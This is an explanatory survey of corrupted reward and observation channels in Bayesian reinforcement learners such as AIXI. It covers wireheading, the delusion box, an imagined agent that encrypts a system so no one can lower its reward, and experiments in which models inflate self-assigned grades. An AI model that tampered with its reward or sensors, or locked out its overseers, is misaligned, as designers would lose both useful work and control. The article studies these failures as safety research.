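# Corrupted reward and observation channels in Bayesian reinforcement learning agents

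## The learning agent, its observations and its reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies programs that learn by trial and error to collect reward. The program (the agent) acts on its surroundings (the environment). After each action, it receives an observation and a number, the reward. With experience, it should choose actions that bring more reward. The reward stands in for what the designer wants, such as points in a video game or a clean floor.

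An idealised Bayesian reinforcement learner starts with a set of hypotheses about how its environment works and assigns each a probability. It revises these probabilities as evidence arrives and takes the action with the highest expected reward under the revised probabilities. The best-known example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but theorists use it as a model of a very capable reward maximiser. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), it is a gold standard for agents acting alone because its hypotheses cover arguably the most general environments.

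A Bayesian reinforcement learning agent learns about the world only through its observations and rewards. Sensors can malfunction, reward functions can contain mistakes, and a capable agent may find ways to alter either. Researchers who study corrupted reward and observation channels ask what a reward maximiser does in these conditions and which designs would keep it doing what its designers intended. Their work is mostly theoretical and relies on proofs and thought experiments.

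### Percepts, histories and hidden states

At each step $t$, the agent chooses an action $a_t$ and the environment returns a percept $e_t = (o_t, r_t)$, consisting of an observation and a reward. The history $h_{<t} = a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$ is the record of all earlier actions and percepts. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing the next action from the history alone. It may be random, giving each action a probability. An environment $\nu$ gives each possible next percept a probability, $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$, given the history and the latest action. Percepts can depend on past actions but not on future ones. The usual simplifying assumptions are that there are finitely many actions and percepts and that rewards lie between 0 and 1 (Leike and Hutter, 2015, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*).

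Textbook reinforcement learning describes the environment by its state. In a Markov decision process, the agent sees the state directly, and the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the state changes in the same way, but the agent receives only a percept whose probability depends on the state. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter ran experiments in a small POMDP, a grid of tiles where the agent senses only whether there is a wall on each of its four sides. A dispenser somewhere on the grid gives a large reward with a fixed probability. Its tile looks exactly like an empty one, so the agent can find it only by standing there and waiting to see whether a reward arrives.

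Hutter's history-based setting does not use states. An environment is any rule that assigns probabilities to the next percept given the entire history. This drops the Markov assumption for percepts, since the next percept may depend on something that happened a million steps earlier. It also drops ergodicity, roughly the assumption that the agent can always get back to where it was, so the environment may contain traps that make a single mistake permanent.

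Aslanides (2016) points out in *AIXIJS* that any environment becomes Markov once the state includes enough of the past, so every history-based environment is a POMDP with a sufficiently large state space. The main difference between the two settings is that POMDP research commonly assumes a finite number of hidden states, while Hutter's theory does not.

It helps to describe both histories and states when studying corrupted signals, and *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) uses both. The agent learns and plans over histories, while the designer's wishes concern states. For example, the owner of a cleaning robot wants the floor to be clean, but the robot has a record of camera images and rewards, from which it may be hard to tell a clean floor from a covered lens.

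It remains to say how an agent trades reward now against reward later. The common choice is geometric discounting, in which a reward $k$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^k$ times as much as an immediate one, for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, define the return from time $t$ as

$$R_t = (1-\gamma)\big(r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2\, r_{t+2} + \cdots\big),$$

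where the factor $1-\gamma$ keeps the total between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as one now, and everything beyond the first 459 steps contributes less than 0.01 to the return. The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$ is the expected return, $V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}(R_t \mid h_{<t})$, and an optimal policy for $\nu$ is one that makes this as large as possible.

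### Bayesian learning and AIXI

An agent that knew its environment would only have to plan. A Bayesian agent has instead an environment class $\mathcal{M}$, a countable set of hypotheses, and a prior weight $w_\nu > 0$ for each hypothesis $\nu$ in it. Its prediction for the next percept is the weighted average of what the hypotheses predict:

$$\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w_\nu\, \nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t).$$

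When the percept arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the ratio between the probability that the hypothesis gave to this percept and the probability that the average gave to it:

$$w_\nu \;\leftarrow\; w_\nu\,\frac{\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)}{\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)}.$$

Hypotheses that predicted well gain weight at the expense of the rest. A hypothesis that gave the percept probability zero drops out for good.

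A dispenser grid with only two tiles, left and right, is easy to work by hand. The dispenser is on the left under hypothesis L and on the right under R. Under both, the agent receives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 when it is on the dispenser's tile, and 0 otherwise. The agent starts with weight 0.5 on each hypothesis, steps on the left tile and receives 0. The probability of this was 0.25 under L and 1 under R, so the weighted average was $0.5 \times 0.25 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.625$. The new weight on L is $0.5 \times 0.25 / 0.625 = 0.2$, and on R it is 0.8. The expected reward is now $0.2 \times 0.75 = 0.15$ from staying on the left and $0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.6$ from moving right, so the agent moves right.

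If the first visit to the left tile had given a reward of 1 instead, the probability of R would have dropped to zero, since R allows no reward there. That inference is correct if rewards come only from dispensers. But if a loose wire produced the 1, the agent would have ruled out the true hypothesis because of a fault, and no later evidence could restore it, because neither of the agent's two hypotheses allows for a loose wire.

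The agent that is Bayes-optimal for a given class and prior picks the policy with the highest value in the mixture $\xi$, treating the average prediction as if it were itself an environment. For an agent that lives until step $m$, and leaving out the constant $1-\gamma$, the rule reads

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\Big(\sum_{k=t}^{m}\gamma^{k-t} r_k\Big)\,\xi(e_{t:m} \mid h_{<t}a_{t:m}).$$

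The expression is easiest to read from the inside out. For each possible future up to the last step, the agent finds the best last action. It then averages over the percepts that could come before that action, finds the best action before those percepts, and repeats these steps back to the present. The plan therefore accounts for what the agent will learn on the way. In the example, stepping on a tile is valuable both for what the agent learns from it and for the reward it may bring.

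AIXI is this agent with a particular class and prior. The class contains every computable environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities some program can calculate, and the weight of an environment is

$$w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)},$$

where $K(\nu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\nu$. Each additional bit halves the weight, so simpler worlds start ahead. To see the effect, suppose that in the two-tile example the program for R were two bits longer than the program for L. The prior would then be 0.8 to 0.2 in favour of L, and the same unrewarded visit to the left tile would leave the two hypotheses level at 0.5 each. Chance needs no separate treatment in this scheme, because, as *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) explains, a noisy environment is just a mixture of deterministic ones. Strictly, the class is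 slightly larger than the computable environments and includes programs that may stop producing percepts, so that the probabilities can add up to less than 1. Leike and Hutter mention that one can read the missing part as the chance that the agent dies, though nothing in their results depends on that reading.

AIXI is not guaranteed to behave well even when all its signals are uncorrupted. Leike and Hutter constructed unlucky priors under which it performs very badly, and *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) notes that Bayesian agents typically function well only if the true environment is in their class, an assumption called realisability. AIXI is model-based, meaning that it predicts percepts and then calculates the value of actions from those predictions. Practical systems are often model-free and estimate the value of actions directly. Every agent with a proof of optimality in this general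 setting was model-based until Kim and Lee constructed a model-free one. The difference matters here because some of the remedies for corrupted reward need access to an explicit model, as Everitt and Hutter observe.

AIXI is idealised in a further way that bears directly on corruption. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, meaning that it treats itself as standing outside its environment. A person playing a video game is in a similar position, seeing the screen and pressing buttons without expecting the game to rewire their brain. A real agent runs on a machine inside the world it acts on. Its sensors, reward function and program are physical, and its actions can in principle affect all of them.

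### From the state of the world to the reward signal

Textbook models usually make the reward a function of the state. Everitt and Hutter object that in the real world a reward function can only take an observation of the state as input, and that observation may be false. In their basic model, an observation function therefore turns the state of the world into an observation, and a reward function turns the observations and actions so far into a number. The agent receives this number as its reward signal and picks its next action, which changes the state.

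They write the possibility of interference into the equations. Let $O_t$ be the observation function at time $t$ and $\tilde{R}_t$ the reward function. Then

$$o_t = C^{o}\big(O_t(s_t)\big), \qquad r_t = C^{r}\big(\tilde{R}_t(a_{1:t},o_{1:t})\big),$$

where $C^{o}$ and $C^{r}$ are corruption functions, which may depend on the current state and on the agent's latest action. The observation function and the reward function each have a corruption function too, which turns yesterday's version into today's: $O_t = C^{O}(O_{t-1})$ and $\tilde{R}_t = C^{R}(\tilde{R}_{t-1})$. Normally all four leave their inputs as they are. A corrupted signal affects one time step, whereas a corrupted function goes on producing wrong outputs until somebody repairs it.

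At each link, Everitt and Hutter ask whether the function or signal can be wrong or misleading as it stands, and whether the agent's actions or some other cause can change it. An error present from the start is a misspecification. A corruption is a change that makes a signal or function differ from what it was meant to be, whether the agent or an accident caused it.

An agent's observations can be wrong because its observation function has an error. For example, a bug in a satellite receiver might make a self-driving car appear to be at its destination when it has not moved. Observations can also mislead when nothing is defective. A vacuum-cleaning robot that is rewarded for not seeing dirt can point its camera at the clean part of the room. An agent can also tamper with its sensors, as when a surveillance agent that is rewarded when there is less crime short-circuits its cameras so that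 no crime appears on them. The extreme case is a delusion box, which is any mechanism through which the agent can rewrite its own inputs before it receives them.

Errors in the reward function are the best documented because they have occurred in practice. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, the designers wanted the agent to win the race, but the agent found that it scored more by going round in a small circle, repeatedly hitting the same targets and crashing into other boats. Corruption of the reward function is so far mostly hypothetical. Everitt and Hutter imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to write its own update, which replaces the reward function with one that always returns the maximum reward.

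When a reward signal is misleading, the fault usually lies in the reward function behind it. An agent playing the game RoadRunner learned to get killed at the end of the first level to avoid the harder second level, even though its points were delivered correctly. The signal is still an obvious target for tampering. In Everitt and Hutter's longest scenario, an automated system administrator notices that one variable in the computer's memory correlates perfectly with its reward. It sets the variable to an enormous value, then encrypts the whole system with its own key so that nobody can lower the value. This is the classic form of wireheading, which means raising observed reward by interfering with how reward is measured or delivered. The word goes back to experiments in the 1950s in which James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains.

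The last link is the agent's choice of action. Here the standing fault would be a wrong model of the world, such as an environment class that leaves out the true environment. The corruption would be a change to the agent's program, as when a robot damages its own processor.

Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that these examples are hypothetical, apart from the two video games and the rats. They picked cases in which a shortcut removes nearly all of the agent's incentive to do what the designer wanted, and they infer that no source of misalignment is much more benign than the others. This inference holds for an agent that can fully exploit each shortcut, but it is little evidence of how often a less capable agent would find one by chance. Their method also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as a time step, an action and an observation. An agent that divides these up differently from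 its designer could go wrong in ways the chain does not show.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019), which superseded this analysis, draws slightly different boundaries. It reserves the word "tampering" for inappropriate influence on the reward process, so the boat going in circles does not count, and it separates tampering with the reward function from tampering with the information that function receives. It also gives a test for when an agent has a reason to interfere with something. The agent must be able to change it, and the change must raise the agent's observed reward. On a causal diagram, this requires a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions, through the thing in question, to a reward. An agent has no such incentive if the path is missing, but it may also have none when the path exists, because an arrow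 shows only that an influence is possible.

### Three ways of supplying the reward

The chain depends on where the reward comes from, and Everitt and Hutter distinguish three setups. In the preprogrammed setup, the designer writes or trains a reward function before launch and nobody updates it while the agent is running. In the human reward setup, a person watches the agent and gives the reward directly, for instance with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on a remote control. In the interactive setup, a component called the reward predictor uses data from a human to learn a reward function while the agent is running, and the agent maximises that function's output.

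Each setup has its own list of things that can become corrupted. A row that lists an observation or the agent's program also covers the function or the value calculation behind it.

| Point of corruption | Preprogrammed | Human reward | Interactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's observation | Yes | Possible, but earns no extra reward | Yes |
| Implemented reward function | Yes | None exists | Yes (the reward predictor) |
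| Reward signal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The human | Not involved after launch | Yes | Yes |
| Human's observation | Not involved after launch | Yes | Yes |
| Training data from the human | None after launch | None apart from the reward | Yes |
| Agent's own program | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The interactive setup has the most weak points, but that does not make it the most dangerous, because the danger also depends on how many of them a good design can protect.

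### Misalignment and true value

To compare designs one needs a measure of how far the agent's goal is from the designer's. Everitt and Hutter build theirs from two utility functions. The agent's utility $u_A$ assigns a number to each complete history; for an ordinary reinforcement learner it is the discounted sum of observed rewards. Other choices are possible, and *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to a general class of them. The human's utility $u_H$ assigns a number to each complete sequence of world states. The two are functions of different things, so one cannot simply subtract one from the other. Everitt and Hutter convert the human's utility into a function of histories by taking its expected value given what the agent has seen and done:

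$$\bar{u}_H(h) = \mathbb{E}_\mu(u_H \mid h),$$

where $\mu$ is the true environment. Misalignment is then the expected absolute difference between the two, for an agent that starts out with policy $\pi$:

$$\text{misalignment} = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\big(\,|u_A - \bar{u}_H|\,\big).$$

Utility functions have no natural zero or unit, so doubling every value or adding ten to each leaves the preferences the same but would change the difference. Everitt and Hutter therefore rescale both functions so that each has an average of 0 and an average square of 1. These averages must be taken over a reference distribution of policies, which they leave unspecified. If the averages covered only the policy being assessed, both expected utilities would be zero and the result that follows would be trivial.

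That result concerns the true value of an agent, its expected human utility $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}(u_H)$, which is roughly how useful it is to the designer. It relates true value to the agent's expected success by its own lights in the actual environment, $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}(u_A)$. (Legg–Hutter intelligence, a better-known measure, averages performance over all computable environments instead.) The derivation takes three steps. First, averaging $\bar{u}_H$ over histories gives the same number as averaging $u_H$ over states, by the law of total expectation. Next, write the human's expected utility as the agent's expected utility minus the difference between them. Finally, note that the average of a difference is never larger than the average of its absolute size. Together:

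$$\mathbb{E}(u_H) = \mathbb{E}(\bar{u}_H) = \mathbb{E}(u_A) - \mathbb{E}(u_A - \bar{u}_H) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}(u_A) - \mathbb{E}\big(|u_A - \bar{u}_H|\big).$$

True value is at least the agent's own expected utility minus misalignment. So an agent that is good at achieving its goal, and whose goal is close to the designer's, must be useful.

The inequality can be far from tight. Subtracting the right-hand side from the left gives a gap of

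$$2\,\mathbb{E}\big(\max(0,\ \bar{u}_H - u_A)\big),$$

which is twice the average amount by which the human's utility exceeds the agent's, counting only the histories where it does. Imagine a cleaning robot whose reward function pays for camera images without dirt. A weak robot never discovers that it could cover the lens, so it vacuums. By its own standard it does poorly, since a covered lens would score much more; say its utility is 0.2. Its owner is pleased, with a utility of 1. Misalignment is 0.8, and the inequality promises a true value of at least $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$, when in fact it is 1. Everitt and Hutter thought that most AI systems of 2018 were in this position: their reward functions would be poor guides if pushed to the extreme, but limited intelligence and physical restrictions kept the systems doing useful things.

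If the robot becomes able to cover the lens and lock the door, its own utility rises to 3 and the owner's falls to −1. Misalignment is then 4, so the guaranteed minimum is $3 - 4 = -1$, which equals the true value. The two are equal because the agent's utility now exceeds the human's on every history it brings about. This supports Everitt and Hutter's expectation that for highly intelligent agents true value will fall rapidly as misalignment grows. The inequality alone does not prove this, since a lower bound cannot show that an agent does harm. The argument also needs the premise that a strong optimiser steers towards histories where its own utility is very high, and on those histories the bound is close to an equality.

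The reward function is the same in both versions of the robot, yet misalignment went from 0.8 to 4. The measure averages over the histories that a particular agent produces, so a flawed reward function can look nearly harmless until an agent can reach the histories where the flaw matters. Once an agent's utility is above the human's, any further reward it gets by wireheading, or corrupting the reward signal, raises its utility and its misalignment by the same amount, so the guarantee to the designer does not improve.

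## Agents that can rewrite their own inputs

Some wireheading takes effort, such as finding the right variable in a computer's memory. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, removed that difficulty by giving agents modelled on AIXI a delusion box that can replace anything the agent is about to receive with anything else. They concluded that an agent uses the box if its own inputs can satisfy its goal, which was true of three of the four agents they studied.

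### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau divide the world into two parts. The inner environment is the ordinary world, which takes an action $a^e_t$ and returns an observation $o^e_t$ (here the reward counts as part of the observation). Between this world and the agent sits the box, a function $d_t$ that turns one observation into another:

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t), \qquad a_t = \langle d_t, a^e_t \rangle.$$

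The second equation means that the agent's full action pairs a program for the box to run with an ordinary action for the inner environment. A cleaning robot could drive left while programming the box to show a spotless floor and a reward of 1. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. The inner environment has no access to the program, so nothing in the world reacts to it. In Everitt and Hutter's later notation, the agent can freely choose the corruption functions $C^o$ and $C^r$.

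The agent does not know at the start that its actions have two parts. It treats the box and the inner environment together as a single unknown environment, and has to infer from experience that the box exists. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to assign the box's existence a high enough probability for their arguments to hold.

### What each agent does with the box

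All four agents plan in the same Bayes-optimal way and differ only in what they maximise. A utility function scores the history so far, and a horizon function sets how much the score at each future step counts. The hypotheses are deterministic programs, and $\rho(h)$ is the total prior weight of the programs consistent with the history $h$.

| Agent | Utility at a given step | Steps that count | Uses the box? |
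|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising | The reward received | The next $m$, equally | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when the observations meet the goal (at most once), otherwise 0 | All, with half the weight for each step of delay | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted its input correctly, otherwise 0 | The next $m$, equally | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | $-\rho(h)$, so fewer surviving hypotheses are better | Only the one $m$ steps ahead | Not consistently |

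For the reward-maximiser, Ring and Orseau calculate how sure it must be that the box exists. Let $P$ be its probability for a box, and let $r$ be the average reward it expects without using one. If it programs the box to output a reward of 1, it gets 1 if there is a box and at least 0 if there is none, so this plan is worth at least $P$. If it leaves the box alone, it gets $r$ in worlds with a box and at most 1 in worlds without one, so this plan is worth at most $Pr + (1-P)$. The agent therefore uses the box once

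$$P > Pr + 1 - P, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad P > \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

With $r = 0.6$ the threshold is $1/1.4$, or about 0.71. With $r = 0.9$ it is $1/1.1$, or about 0.91. An agent that already gets a high reward has less to gain, so it needs to be more confident. But the threshold is below 1 whenever $r$ is below 1, so an agent with growing confidence will eventually exceed it.

The agent switches at this point at the latest, and may switch much earlier. The calculation assumes that if there is no box, an agent that tries to use one gets no reward, while an agent that does not try gets the maximum. If sending a program to a nonexistent box does not reduce the agent's reward, the two plans yield the same reward in worlds without a box, and any probability above zero that there is a box is enough to make the agent switch.

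The reward-maximiser chooses the false reward without being deceived. It correctly predicts that its next reward will be 1, and it can know that its own program produced the 1. The box can also leave the rest of the observation unchanged, so the agent may accurately observe that the floor is filthy while it collects the maximum reward for cleanliness. Its utility is the number it receives, whether or not that number is true, so learning which rewards are false would not change its choice. Some proposed remedies therefore define utility over the agent's model of the world instead of its inputs.

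The goal-seeking agent also uses the box, because it can tell that it has reached the goal only from its observations. Suppose its goal is to see the view from a mountain top, the box needs 3 steps to display the right sequence of images, and the climb takes 10. Utility halves with each step of delay, so the box is worth at least $P \times 2^{-3}$ and the climb at most $2^{-10}$. The agent prefers the box once $P$ exceeds $2^{-7}$, which is less than 1%.

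A prediction-seeking agent scores best when its inputs are easy to predict. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half the weight of the remaining hypotheses, so the agent makes roughly $-\log_2$ of a hypothesis's prior weight in errors before settling on it. Suppose the worlds containing a box that can rewrite the agent's inputs have a combined weight of $2^{-20}$, and the true world has a weight of $2^{-1000}$. The agent would need about 20 errors to become convinced that there is a box, but about 1,000 to learn the whole world. It stops learning about the world long before that and programs the box to output something simple.

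Ring and Orseau compare this behaviour to drug use. The comparison fits the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents better than the reward-maximiser, because they have to replace their observations and so can no longer observe the world. The reward-maximiser has to replace only its reward, so it can still watch for threats. This matters when Ring and Orseau let the environment damage the agent's program.

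### Why the knowledge-seeking agent abstains

The knowledge-seeking agent gains utility by eliminating hypotheses. If it programs the box to output a row of zeros, it will see zeros, as every hypothesis that includes a box predicted. This eliminates none of those hypotheses, so $\rho(h)$ cannot fall below the combined weight of all worlds with a box. By observing the inner environment, which it could not do if it used the box constantly, the agent can also eliminate worlds that have a box but differ in other ways, and bring $\rho(h)$ down towards the weight of the true world alone.

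Orseau gave a shorter version of the argument to Muehlhauser (2013) in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, saying that an agent cannot supply itself with new knowledge because it already knows what it would put in. He suspected that knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial utility function with this property.

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and support them with "arguments" because they are less rigorous than theorems and proofs. Their statement about the knowledge-seeking agent is also narrower than the others. It is only that a version of the agent that already knows the true environment when it plans will not use the box consistently. They expect an agent that has to learn the environment to eventually behave the same way. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, then proved a related result. For a class of horizon functions, the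 knowledge-seeking agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, which means that the gap between its policy's value and the best achievable value almost surely shrinks to zero.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. That conclusion seems too strong. The agent leaves the delusion box alone because its goal is to gain information about the world, and few owners would want an agent only for that. A knowledge-seeking cleaning robot would have no reason to clean a floor once it knew what the result would be.

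Orseau told Muehlhauser that the 2011 knowledge-seeking agent works only in deterministic environments, because it may treat noise as information and stare at a detuned television forever. He added that one could well call this self-delusion.

An entropy-seeking agent maximises surprise, so it looks for inputs to which it gave a low probability. If every hypothesis is deterministic, an input can be surprising only because the agent does not yet know which hypothesis is true. If hypotheses can include chance, an input can also be surprising because it is random. Suppose an agent can either watch a screen that shows one of 1,024 equally likely patterns at each step or open a door. It has two equally likely hypotheses, which agree about the screen but disagree about what is behind the door. Watching the screen gives 10 bits of surprise at every step, while opening the door gives 1 bit, once.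 An entropy-seeking agent therefore watches the screen and never learns which hypothesis is true.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, solved this by changing the utility function. Their agent maximises information gain, the drop in uncertainty about which hypothesis is true:

$$u = \mathrm{Ent}(w_{\text{before}}) - \mathrm{Ent}(w_{\text{after}}), \qquad \mathrm{Ent}(w) = -\sum_{\nu} w_\nu \log_2 w_\nu.$$

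In the example, the patterns on the screen are equally likely under both hypotheses, so watching them changes no weights and gains no information. Opening the door settles which hypothesis is true and gains 1 bit. Orseau and colleagues showed that the new agent does not count noise as information and avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps. It also learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states that maximising surprise and maximising information gain are equivalent for classes of deterministic environments. But *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) gives an example in which an agent may fail to seek knowledge even without noise. In that example, the hypotheses include programs that may stop producing percepts, and the probabilities are not rescaled to add up to 1.

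Noise also weakens the argument that a knowledge-seeker will avoid the delusion box. Ring and Orseau's box runs a program that the agent wrote, so the agent can predict its output. A box with access to random numbers would give an entropy-seeking agent an endless supply of the unpredictable observations it seeks, but an agent that maximises information gain would still learn nothing from it.

Aslanides tested the agents on a 10-by-10 grid, with a tile that emits random percepts next to the starting position. Two versions of the entropy-seeking agent stayed to watch the tile and stopped exploring, while the agent that maximises information gain explored normally. Without this tile, the only source of chance was a dispenser that paid out 75% of the time, but it still affected exploration. With a model that left every tile uncertain, the information-gain agent visited 99% of the reachable tiles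 in 200 steps on average, compared with 87% and 73% for the two entropy-seekers. The 73% is partly an artefact, because the planning algorithm handles that agent's unbounded utility badly.

### Whether a trainer can keep the agent away

Specialists in AIXI have objected to the claim that a reward-maximiser will seize control of its reward. A trainer who controls the reward can give very low rewards whenever the agent starts to investigate its sensors, much as adults teach children to avoid danger. AIXI explores only when it expects exploration to increase its reward, so it might come to believe that tampering is a bad idea and never collect the evidence that would correct this belief. The objection is to Ring and Orseau's assumption that the agent has already explored enough to be confident about the box.

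The objection has some support. Aslanides describes a theorem that AIXI can settle permanently on a suboptimal policy because further exploration does not seem worthwhile. He also built a Bayesian agent that gave a high probability to the neighbouring tiles being traps. It expected to lose 5 points per step forever in a trap, whereas it lost 1 point per step by waiting in the corner. The agent stayed in its corner for the whole run, so it never discovered that the grid contained no traps. An agent can therefore avoid a feared action indefinitely, even when the fear is baseless. However, Aslanides wrote this fear into the prior instead of having the agent learn it, and the fear also stopped the agent from doing anything useful.

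A variation on the threshold calculation illustrates what a trainer would have to do to deter tampering. Suppose the agent earns 0.6 per step for honest work and discounts with $\gamma = 0.99$. Tampering takes ten steps, during which the agent earns nothing. If it succeeds, it receives 1 at every step from then on, which is worth as much as earning $0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$ per step from the start. If it fails, the trainer never rewards it again. Tampering is then worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeds $0.6/0.90$, or about 0.66. If honest work earned 0.9 per step, the chance would have to exceed 0.995, and at 0.95 tampering would never be worthwhile. But if the trainer lets the agent go back to earning 0.6 after a failed attempt, a 16% chance of success is enough. Higher rewards for honest work and lasting punishment therefore both help, although a trainer who punishes an agent forever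 also loses the use of it.

This strategy is weak because the trainer can punish only unfinished or failed attempts. Once the box works, it converts a low reward into a 1. A punished attempt shows the agent how the trainer responds to tampering, but gives it little evidence about what happens after tampering succeeds. The agent may get that evidence in other ways, such as from a manual, from watching another machine, or from a loose wire that happens to produce a reward. AIXI's environment class includes worlds in which the trainer's control ends as soon as the tampering is complete, and such evidence would raise the weight AIXI gives those worlds.

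Those who raise the objection expect the trainer to have control at first. They think some strategies could preserve that control indefinitely, but acknowledge that this might be very hard in practice over long periods. The objection is a good reply to the claim that a reward-maximiser would start tampering at once. It gives much less reason to think that an agent would refrain from tampering once it understood how it works.

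### Experiments on planners and learners

Aslanides also built a small demonstration of wireheading in AIXIjs, his browser-based implementation of AIXI-like agents. One tile of the grid alters the agent's sensors so that every later reward is the largest integer JavaScript can safely handle, about $10^{16}$, compared with 100 for a payout from the dispenser. The agent, a Bayesian planner that looks six steps ahead, begins by searching for the dispenser. When the special tile comes within six steps, it gives up the search and goes straight to the tile. After that, every action brings the same reward and the agent does nothing useful.

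This is a single illustrative run. The agent headed for the tile before it had ever stepped on it, so its model must already have included the tile's effect. The demonstration therefore shows that a planner will choose to wirehead if it knows how and plans far enough ahead, but not how an agent would discover the opportunity. The size of the reward also makes the choice easier than in Ring and Orseau's setting, where the box can add at most $1-r$ per step.

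The demonstration also provides little information about learners that have no explicit model. These learners tend to repeat whatever has brought reward before, so they must first find a way to tamper by chance. On Aslanides's standard grid, a model-free algorithm called Q-learning rarely found even the dispenser within 200 steps while making occasional random moves, so it could easily have missed a special tile too.

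In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) trained language models that could grade their own work. They first proved a result about optimal behaviour in a case like Ring and Orseau's, but with no uncertainty about the box. Suppose that one action, wireheading, is available in every state and always yields an observed reward of 1, while ordinary work yields at most $r_{\text{task}} < 1$ per step. Wireheading forever is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$. Doing one step of work first and then behaving optimally is worth at most $r_{\text{task}} + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Wireheading is therefore better by at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$, which is positive for every discount factor.

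Africa and Ting trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. They used REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes outputs more likely when they earn more reward than usual. In the control condition, the reward was an external score. In a second condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In a third condition, the model's grade replaced the external score as the reward.

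The effect was largest for summaries. When Llama's own grade was its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the external score stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. The average grade exceeded the average score by about 0.92. But the gap was already about 0.55 when the grade had no effect on the reward, so the incentive accounts for roughly 0.37 of it. Some of the remaining gap may arise because the external score, ROUGE, measures word overlap with a reference summary and is often low even for decent summaries. On film reviews, the gap was only about 0.20 when the grade was the reward. Mistral inflated its grades but still got 75% of the arithmetic right.

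The experiment shows that a learner can wirehead without planning to. The models did not need to work out where their reward came from. High grades earned high rewards, so the algorithm made high grades more likely. It stopped favouring good answers because they no longer affected the reward. However, the models had to produce a grade in every round, so they were almost certain to find the opportunity.

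In Africa and Ting's experiment, inflating the grade was the best way to get reward. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, by contrast, examined a case in which giving up the task to tamper was a mistake even when judged by observed reward. The agents learned by PPO, a widely used model-free algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. Their main task was to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They received a reward for reaching the goal and a "satiation" reward for relieving three needs that grew over time. Seeing something new relieved one need, picking up an object another, and opening or closing a door the third.

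Each need started at 0.5. The agent's overall drive $D$ was the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it started at 0.75, and the satiation reward at each step was the amount by which $D$ fell. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - D_T \le 0.75.$$

No agent could earn more than 0.75 in this way. Metoyer then gave some agents a reset action that set all three needs to zero, which acted as a delusion box with a limited reward. On each of 200 sampled layouts, the best route found to the goal earned at least 1.46 in total and used the reset only once or twice. An optimal agent would therefore have tampered a little and still completed the task.

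With the reset action, the PPO agents learned the task in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, they learned in 0 of 20 runs with the reset and 20 of 20 without it. The agents that failed collected more than 90% of the maximum satiation reward, but their actions were nearly random. In some settings they used the reset less often than a random policy would have, so it would be misleading to say they had become fixated on it. Metoyer summarizes the result as PPO failing to learn the task.

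Metoyer suggests, but did not test, that frequent small rewards for satiation may drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal. An agent that acts at random uses the reset about once every seven steps, which is often enough to keep its needs low and earn most of the satiation reward. The training logs fit this explanation, since nearly every agent reached the goal at some point but few learned to do so reliably. The results come from one algorithm with nearly fixed settings on two small tasks. Metoyer did not vary the setting that encourages random behaviour, which could matter a great deal.

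Ring and Orseau's analysis would not have predicted this failure, because it concerns agents that maximise their utility perfectly. Limiting the reward from tampering removes an optimal agent's reason to abandon its task, but it may not protect a learner that still acts mostly at random. In one of the main settings, agents that could tamper with a satiation reward by resetting it learned the task in 1 of 20 runs, compared with 11 of 20 with no satiation reward and 20 of 20 with a satiation reward they could not reset.

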